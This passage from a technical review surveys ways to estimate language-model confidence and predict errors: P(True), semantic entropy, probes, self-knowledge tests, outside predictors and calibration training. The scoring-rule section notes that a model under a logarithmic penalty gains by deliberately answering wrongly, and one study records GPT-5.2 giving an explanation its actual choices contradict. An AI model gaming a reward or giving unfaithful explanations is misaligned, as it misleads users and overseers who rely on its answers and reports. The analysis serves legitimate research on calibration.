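For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model judge a finished answer. The prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". This takes one extra call, in which the model needs to produce only one token.

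Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 marked examples made it reasonably calibrated but did less to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before it judged one of them also helped. If the list has "Thomas Jefferson" twice and "James Monroe" once, for example, the model can compare the candidates. This improvement was large for short answers and smaller for computer code and worked maths solutions.

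A weakness of P(True) is that the model judges the answer with the same knowledge that produced it. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. A model is more likely to rate its own errors as plausible.

### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

If a model is torn between two answers, it will often give different ones when someone asks again. Self-consistency turns this into a number. The developer asks the same question K times, with some randomness in the replies, and computes

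self-consistency = (replies that match the most common answer) / K

Estimating confidence from how often K repeated answers agree requires access only to the model's text output, but the model must generate all K answers in full. The method works well for letters and numbers, which a program can compare. A program that compares sentences word by word would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers.

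Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, get around this by grouping answers by meaning. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1. (They also took one answer at a low temperature, and this was the answer they graded.)
2. Group the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. In the main tests GPT-3.5 decided this. It compared each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and an answer that matched none of them started a new group.
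3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p.

When the provider doesn't share probabilities, the developer can use each group's share of the ten answers as its p. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy, and it seems to work almost as well. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), the AUROCs of the two versions differed by at most 0.013 on five question sets with Falcon-7B, an older open model.

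Suppose ten replies to "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" fall into three groups: six give 1889, three give 1887 and one gives 1900. The discrete version is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. For ten answers, entropy ranges from 0 when all have the same meaning to ln 10, or 2.30, when all have different meanings. Self-consistency in this example is 60%. It would still be 60% if the other four replies had named four different years, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

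To convert a semantic entropy such as the example's 0.90 into a probability of error, a developer has to recalibrate it on a set of marked answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by ln k, where k is the number of samples, so that it runs from 0 to 1. This turns the example's 0.90 into 0.39, which still isn't a probability of error. The score also applies to the question rather than to any one reply, so a user who saw "1900" would get the same 0.90 as a user who saw "1889".

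Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations, its AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. Semantic entropy and P(True) needed comparable computation, since this version of P(True) also showed the model all the sampled answers. But P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and all six models are now old, so the gap may be smaller today. Semantic entropy's AUROC also varies widely by subject. With Falcon-7B, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* gives AUROCs for the standard version ranging from 0.665 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to 0.831 on life-science questions.

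Sampling the answers takes a lot of compute, and grouping them adds to that. Grouping ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and the judging model may have to make each comparison in both directions.

Longer texts require even more computation. For biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each text into factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question, and the researchers averaged the entropy across each claim's questions. On the 150 claims, this average separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

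### Errors that repeated answers miss

The algorithm can group answers incorrectly. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1 October 1998" in some replies and "1998" in another. The algorithm put these in separate groups and therefore marked a correct answer as doubtful.

Small samples can cause mistakes in the other direction, making the entropy too low. If a model gives a second answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time, and the measured entropy will be 0 even though the model's answers vary.

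More samples won't help detect an error that the model makes every time. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to catch confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and they exclude misconceptions that the model learned from its training data. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning is the same in the model's most probable reply and all 15 random samples. No threshold on agreement can separate such errors from right answers that are repeated just as consistently. Repeated errors aren't rare. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, six of the 17 errors came back in all three extra answers.

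*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out that token probabilities can in principle catch some of the wrong answers a model repeats, because the model may still give their tokens a low probability. This is most plausible when the developer samples at a low temperature, which makes the leading answer come up more often than its probability implies. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives the same answer ten times in a row probably assigns it a high probability.

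### Repeated answers from reasoning models

Most of the research above used models that answer straight away. A reasoning model may try and discard several solutions within a single reply, so asking it the same question again might reveal less about its uncertainty. Each repeat also requires generating another full chain of thought.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models of moderate size, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 sets of questions. Each model answered every question ten times, using up to 60,000 tokens per attempt, and stated its confidence with each answer. The researchers then drew smaller random samples of these attempts, took the majority answer from each sample, and scored it by its average stated confidence, by self-consistency, and by the average of the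 two. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Signal | Attempts | Maths | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

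Combining stated confidence with self-consistency over only two attempts does better than using either signal alone with eight. Much of this is probably because stated confidence breaks ties. Two attempts either agree or disagree, so self-consistency can sort the questions into just two groups, and it can't rank a right answer above a wrong one in the same group. Stated confidence ranks the answers within each group.

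Self-consistency was weaker than stated confidence on average, but with eight attempts it did better on four of the 17 sets: law, physics, engineering and the AIME competition problems. Its lead was tiny in physics and engineering but clear in law, where it scored 0.668 against 0.594 for stated confidence. The AIME result rests on only 60 problems, and stated confidence did substantially better there when the request for it was simpler.

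In a separate comparison with gpt-oss-20b, self-consistency was a markedly worse measure of confidence when the model reasoned at length than when it answered briefly, even with the same total number of tokens. This fits the idea that long reasoning resolves some of the model's uncertainty before it answers, sometimes in favor of a wrong answer.

Asking a reasoning model of this kind for a second answer therefore seems worthwhile, but asking for six more seems much less so. It isn't clear whether this holds for frontier models, because the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues had too few errors to show whether combining the two signals helps.

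### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer will be right. The usual kind is logistic regression:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token in one layer, often several thousand numbers, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher has the model answer many questions, marks the answers, and finds the weights w and the constant b that best predict the marks. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations at the last token of the question, in every fifth layer, and tested each one on questions left out of its training. Probes like these give a score before the model starts its answer. Computing the score takes very little computing power, since it is a single weighted sum, and most of the effort goes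 into collecting marked answers for training.

The idea goes back to P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", which Kadavath and colleagues introduced alongside P(True). They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know", so the ideal prediction was 67%. They added an output to the model and trained it along with the rest of the model, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

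Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) on subjects outside its training data, with these AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model:

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Missing word in a story (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

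The last column shows results after training on the subjects in the first four rows, so the word problems were new in both cases. A signal trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well but did little better than chance on the stories. Its values for the stories were also inaccurate. Nearly all were low, and their Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would give. Training on more subjects helped even with the unfamiliar word problems, which suggests that part of what P(IK) measures applies across subjects.

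P(IK) also rose appropriately when Kadavath and colleagues added helpful material to the prompt, such as a document containing the answer to a trivia question or a correct hint for a maths problem, even though they had trained it only on questions without such help.

Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe on the final layer of each of their six models, with 400 marked questions per subject. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and did worse when the training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Probes typically fail this way because they can learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, and that knowledge loses its value when the questions change. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations often predict its errors only about as well as another model's activations do, though they have a modest advantage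 on factual questions where the models disagree.

### Whether internal confidence affects what a model does

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a signal that predicts a model's errors also affects the model's decision to answer or abstain. They turned questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options and ran the experiment in four phases.

In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 questions with no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the temperature-corrected probability of each chosen option and used a second query to ask the model for its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

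The second phase added an option to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. When its confidence was 10 points higher, its chance of abstaining was about 12 points lower. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as question difficulty, how easily Wikipedia searches turned up relevant text, or the wording of the question. Stated confidence added separate information in all four models, even though it was worse at predicting correctness.

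These are correlations, so in the third phase the researchers intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it had little preference between them. They subtracted the second set's average activations from the first's, then added or subtracted the resulting direction while the model responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without intervention, 66.5% at the strongest setting toward low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting toward high confidence.

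That is a very large effect, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built it from the gap between the best answer and the abstain option, so it may partly be a direction for abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it seems, because Gemma always picked the most probable option, so moving probability away from abstaining reduces abstention almost by definition. The second phase is better evidence on this point, because the researchers measured confidence before there was an option to abstain.

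In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Higher thresholds produced more abstention, but the models did not apply them accurately. When its corrected confidence was 80%, a model should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%, Gemma at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. Gemma hardly reacted to the original instruction, so the researchers tested 20 paraphrases. With 13 of these, it abstained on more than 80% of the questions at the 100% threshold, and the researchers used the one with the highest abstention rate. A developer who writes "answer only if you are at least 80% sure" should measure the confidence level below which the model actually abstains.

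Abstention also improved accuracy only modestly. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half the questions in the second phase, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Gemma's answers were right 59.2% of the time when the intervention made it most cautious and 53.7% when least cautious. A model can act on its confidence and still avoid few errors if that confidence is only weakly related to whether its answers are right.

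### The signals on the same questions

AUROCs from different studies are hard to compare because the questions and models differ, and even similar questions can give different results. Kumaran and colleagues used one set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions to fit the temperature and a second set of 1,000 for the experiment. GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on the first set and 0.746 on the second, a difference much too large to be chance.

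Within the experimental set, token probabilities had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in all four models: 0.746 against 0.546 for GPT-4o, 0.703 against 0.604 for Qwen, 0.681 against 0.559 for DeepSeek and 0.631 against 0.533 for Gemma. Recalibration lowered the ECE of GPT-4o's stated confidence from 0.266 to 0.001 but did not improve its AUROC. Like Signal A, the recalibrated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated and nearly useless for finding errors.

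The last three columns of the table give AUROCs from three studies that each tested several signals on the same questions. The figures from Kumaran and colleagues are for Gemma 3 27B, the only model they probed. Those from Del and colleagues are for the sciences other than maths.

| Signal | Access and added cost | Typical failure | Kumaran and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | Del and colleagues |
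|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text; a few tokens or one short call | Clusters on high values and changes with the wording | 0.53 | – | 0.74 (one attempt), 0.78 (eight) |
| Token probability | Probabilities; nothing extra, or one short call for P(True) | Spreads over different wordings; overconfident after further training | 0.63 | 0.70 (P(True), with sampled answers) | – |
| Repeated answers | Text; two to ten full answers, plus grouping for free text | Misses errors that the model repeats | – | 0.79 (semantic entropy) | 0.67 (two attempts), 0.76 (eight) |
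| Probe | Activations; almost nothing per question, but many marked answers beforehand | Weakens on new subjects | 0.59 | 0.69 | – |

None of the three studies covers all four signals, and none includes a frontier model from 2026. Stated confidence did poorly in the first study, but that result may not apply to current models. Kumaran and colleagues allowed no reasoning and asked for confidence as one of ten phrases in a second query, while the newer models that Meyer and colleagues tested reached AUROCs above 0.9 on trivia with a plain number. A developer with only text access can combine the stated number with a second attempt when the question justifies the extra tokens. If the provider shares probabilities and the task is multiple choice without written reasoning, the developer can use the probability of the chosen letter, which takes no extra tokens and was a better guide than stated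 confidence in every model that Kumaran and colleagues tested.

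## Whether a model knows its errors better than an outside observer

Most of the signals described so far come from the model that gave the answer, which seems the obvious source because people usually know better than a bystander whether they are guessing. If a different model can predict the errors equally well, nobody needs to rely on the answering model's self-assessment. A user could have a second model judge the answer, and a company could use one predictor for every model it buys, including closed ones.

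The question is whether models have privileged knowledge, meaning information about a model's correctness that only its own internal states carry. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, illustrate the idea with a thermometer. A sleeping person has their temperature taken and is shown the reading when they wake up. They can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who saw the reading. By the paper's definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. Without that advantage, a self-report is no different in practice from an outside evaluation.

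In one experiment, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then reported whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did. A model's stated confidence in an answer could also rest on text that anyone can read, though the experiment tested reports of temperature, not correctness.

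### How the test works

To test for privileged knowledge, researchers build two predictors of the same model's errors. One uses the model's own activations, or is the model itself after some training. The other uses a different model. Both learn from the same marked answers, and the researchers compare them on the same new questions:

advantage = AUROC(own predictor) − AUROC(outside predictor)

A model that predicts its own errors better than an outside model does may not have privileged knowledge of them, because it may simply be the more capable of the two. Researchers therefore swap the roles and check whether each model does best on its own errors. The outside observer also needs comparable evidence. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) gives its outside classifier features such as hedging words and sentence counts from the reasoning a model wrote before judging its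 own confidence, so both draw on that text.

### Models predicting one another

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each to predict its own errors and the other's on MMLU questions. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw the answer.

| Predictor | Whose errors | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
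|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Its own | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen's | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama's | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Its own | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the answers were visible, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, and its lead was larger on Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which makes it more likely to detect a wrong answer. Qwen gets 83.5% of the MMLU questions right, and Llama gets 78.3%. Hiding the answers removed most of the benefit of this knowledge, and the two models then predicted Llama's errors about equally well.

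The paper emphasises accuracy, which is a poor guide here. Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time, but assuming that Llama was always right would have scored 78.3%. The AUROCs are more informative and are consistent with a slight self-advantage. Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's for predicting Qwen's errors, but only 0.006 higher for predicting Llama's. In two pairs of smaller models, the better predictor's lead was also larger on its own errors, by 0.010 and 0.018. These differences are so small that they may well be due to chance.

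Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without training any of them. Each row of the table gives the AUROCs for predicting one model's errors.

| Whose errors | Mistral-7B predicts | Qwen2.5-7B predicts | Llama3.1-8B predicts | Qwen3-8B predicts | Gemma3-4B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.633 (own) | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | 0.695 (own) | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
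| Llama3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | 0.717 (own) | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.794 (own) | 0.633 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | 0.587 (own) |

Qwen3-8B was the best of the five models at predicting every model's errors, so it was the only one that predicted its own errors better than the others did. Mistral was the worst of the five at predicting its own.

### What a predictor learns from marked answers

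If a model has little special insight into itself, a predictor of its errors may work better when trained on answers from many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as such a predictor, which they call a generalized correctness model. They used marked answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and told it which model had given each answer. On MMLU, its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors each trained on a single model's answers. Qwen3-8B predicted even its own errors better after training on all eight models' answers (AUROC 0.867) than after training on its own alone (0.835).

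Removing parts of the input showed what the predictor had learned. It had learned in part which questions models tend to get wrong, since this helped even when the input contained no answer. It also checked answers against its own knowledge and used their phrasing, because accuracy fell when it was given only the chosen letter instead of the full reply. Removing the answering model's name had little effect on ranking, lowering the AUROC of the letter-only version from 0.852 to 0.847.

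The predictor trained on MMLU separated correct from incorrect TriviaQA answers about as well as one trained on TriviaQA itself, with an AUROC of 0.896 compared with 0.895. Its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023, but recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031.

How much the generalized predictor improves on a model's self-assessment depends on the model. On MMLU, Llama3-70B's P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.584, while the predictor reached 0.849 on the same answers. That comparison favours the predictor, which was trained on thousands of marked answers, while Llama had none to learn from. For the newer Qwen3-32B, P(True) reached 0.861 without any such training, and the predictor reached 0.877. That is still a good result for a predictor that was not trained on Qwen3-32B's answers, but the lead is small.

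### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues replied in April 2026 that this kind of comparison can hide privileged knowledge. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained probes on its own activations, on those of the other two models, and on those of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. Every probe used only activations from the question.

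On the full question sets, the own-state probes did not consistently outperform the outside probes. Gemma's did slightly better on factual questions, but its activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' errors, which suggests that they are just more informative in general.

However, the three models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose a probe reads model B and always predicts correctly whether B is right, but has no information about model A. With 80% agreement, its predictions would also be correct for A on 80% of the questions, so it would look like a good outside observer of A. It would be wrong on the other 20%, where exactly one of the two models is right.

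Testing on those disagreements therefore prevents a probe from scoring well by predicting B's success instead of A's. Ashuach and colleagues still trained the probes on all questions. A probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to predict the opposite of B's result and scored perfectly without any information about A.

On the disagreements, own-state probes beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. The lead was about 5%, but this doesn't mean five points of AUROC. It is the share of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1 that the own-state probe closed:

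gap closed = (AUROC(own) − AUROC(outside)) / (1 − AUROC(outside))

When the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a possible outside observer, the own-state probes for the original three models still led by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, and seven of the nine leads remained statistically significant. Together with the percentages, these leads imply that the own-state probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements. These figures are averages over all layers, and in the best layers the lead reached up to 0.081. But even the own-state probes were not much use for deciding which answers to trust.

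The size of the lead is also hard to interpret. A probe that reads B's activations picks up signs that B will succeed, and these point the wrong way for A on questions where exactly one model is right. This may account for some of the lead. The lead still suggests that each model's activations carry information specific to that model, since two probes with only shared information would do equally well. It is weaker evidence of how much a user would gain by switching from an outside probe to an own-state one. A user faces all the questions, where the gain was close to zero, and can't identify those where exactly one model is right without already knowing the correct answers.

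In mathematics, the own-state probes had no advantage even on the disagreements, and on GSM1K the outside probes mostly did better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's structure makes it hard for every model, whereas remembering a fact depends on what a particular model stored. The layer-by-layer results fit this account for factual questions, where the own-state lead was near zero in the early layers, appeared at around layer 10 to 15, and grew toward the end. But when the researchers reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their performance above chance, so much of what the probes detect is probably how familiar the topic is.

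The mathematics result doesn't rule out privileged knowledge that appears during the reasoning, because the probes used only the question. GSM1K also had only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of models.

The bigger limitation is that the models in the study are smaller than frontier models. Frontier models may remember more unusual facts that an outsider can't guess, or they may agree with each other so often that privileged knowledge has little left to explain. Results from the one larger model in the study, Qwen-3-32B, suggest a similar but weaker effect. It had a significant advantage on disagreements in TriviaQA and HotpotQA (0.022 and 0.015) and none in Mintaka.

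### Whether models explain themselves better than others can

Another test of self-knowledge is whether models can predict their own behaviour, which is different from predicting whether they are correct. A model that diagnoses heart disease in every patient with chest pain is easy to predict and often wrong. Anyone who knows its rule can predict its diagnoses, but predicting its errors also requires knowing which patients have heart disease, and the model may have no information about that.

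Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including ones from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its decision on a similar case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

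gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model, over 7,000 pairs of cases. To test for privileged knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
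| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations were better than another model's, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. But another model's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of an explanation's usefulness doesn't come from self-knowledge. The advantage of the model's own explanation is roughly one percentage point of accuracy or less. Some of it may come from access to the written reasoning behind the decision, although the Gemma models, which don't write such reasoning, also had an advantage.

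Explanations can also mislead. For 5 to 15% of them, all five predictors wrongly predicted the model's answer to a similar case after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to say whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function with parameters named "max" and "min", but almost never did so when they were renamed "a" and "b". They trained each of the two models on 23,944 examples of its own behaviour and, in a separate run, on the same number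 of examples of the other's. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new examples per model, each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data.

The two results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues showed the outsider one decision, for which it had to invent a reason, while Karvonen and colleagues gave theirs thousands of examples of the other model's behaviour. That many examples could easily erase a modest self-advantage. The models also differed greatly in size, and a yes-or-no prediction may draw on different information than a written explanation. Karvonen and colleagues mention an earlier study that found an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task. They suggest that such effects may be fragile or may need more training data to appear across varied behaviour.

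### Predicting errors from the difficulty of the question

The simplest outside predictors, often called assessors, use only the question, not the language model's activations, to estimate whether the model will answer correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes an assessor based on 18 kinds of demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each demand, usually from 0 to 5, and a nineteenth score measured how hard the answer was to guess. A classifier then learned from one model's results which combinations of scores predicted failure. On familiar kinds of task, it separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives and was better calibrated. On new tasks and benchmarks, it predicted results substantially better than those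 alternatives.

Other assessors have done much worse. *PredictaBoard* (2025) tested many pairs of assessor and language model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most pairs had AUROCs near 0.5, and the best few came close to 0.7. The question-only predictors that Xiao and colleagues trained on MMLU scored a little higher, at about 0.70 to 0.76.

Difficulty is easier to predict for some questions than for others. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) measures this with R², the share of the variation in difficulty that a predictor accounts for. A small language model, RoBERTa, reached 0.646 on a set of structured reasoning problems. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun-like blank refers to, every baseline except Claude Sonnet 5 scored about 0 or lower, which is no better than assuming every question is equally hard. People also struggle to judge which of two WinoGrande questions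 is harder, matching the measured difficulty only 73.4% of the time.

An outside predictor does much better when it also reads the answer. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents a small predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.88 on 1,953 test examples, compared with 0.65 for the models' own stated confidence. On 397 questions, the models had given both right and wrong answers. The predictor ranked the right ones higher, which it could not have done from the difficulty of the question alone.

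Such predictors need marked answers for training, as recalibration does. A developer who has a few thousand can probably predict errors better with an outside predictor that reads the answer than with the model's own report, especially if that report is weak. Without marked answers, it still makes sense to have a more capable model judge the answer, as Qwen3-8B did for the four other models in the untrained comparison.

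## Training models to report accurate confidence

A developer who can change a model's weights can train it to state its confidence more accurately, in addition to reading its signals. Whether this works depends on how the training scores answers, because the usual scoring doesn't reward a model for expressing doubt.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with any chance of being right then scores higher on average than "I don't know", even if that chance is 1%. Kalai and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and apply it to both benchmarks and training.

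A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, answering beats "I don't know" only when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right gains points on average by answering if p > (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

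This penalty uses only one threshold, so a model trained with t = 0.75 isn't rewarded for distinguishing an 80% chance of being right from a 99% chance. Averaging over all thresholds can reward accurate confidence across the whole range. Multiplying the scores by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, without changing whether answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that states confidence q should answer at every threshold below q. Averaging its scores evenly over thresholds from 0 to 1, and doubling the result, gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

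### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use exactly this reward, written as correctness minus the Brier penalty:

R = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

Suppose a model scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its reward is that score minus the squared difference between the score and its stated confidence, q. If its chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A model that honestly states a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average. If it raises that chance to 70% and says so, it earns 0.49. The reward therefore favours both honest confidence and better answers.

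The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but some other proper scoring rules fail here. Suppose the penalty is logarithmic, so that a right answer costs −ln q and a wrong one −ln(1 − q). For p = 0.2, an honest attempt earns

0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.30

Under a logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% has no penalty and scores 0, which is better than the expected score of an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of being right, p, is below about 65%. Reducing the penalty's weight lowers this threshold but never to zero, because the expected penalty is many times larger than p when p is very small. The Brier penalty avoids the problem as long as its weight is no more than 1. At a weight of 2, an honest attempt with p = 0.2 would have an expected score of −0.12, so the model would again do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

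The training usually uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several replies to each question, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes the tokens in above-average replies more likely and those in below-average replies less likely. For example, a model might give two right answers, with 90% and 60% confidence, and two wrong ones, with 90% and 30%. A reward for correctness alone gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0, so it treats the two mistakes alike. Damani's reward gives them 0.99, 0.84, −0.81 and −0.09, so training discourages the confident mistake most.

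### Lower confidence or better ranking

Damani and colleagues reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy. Three groups have since repeated the method as a baseline for their own: Lee and Lee (2026) in *RL-ARC*; Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*; and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. All three trained small open-weight models on maths problems. The table shows averages over each group's maths tests.

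| Model and source | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and Lee | None | 41.2% | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| | Damani's reward | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, Lee and Lee | None | 55.6% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| | Damani's reward | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, Fan and colleagues | None | 43.9% | 0.47 | 0.64 |
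| | Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| | Damani's reward | 68.2% | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues | None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| | Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| | Damani's reward | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 |

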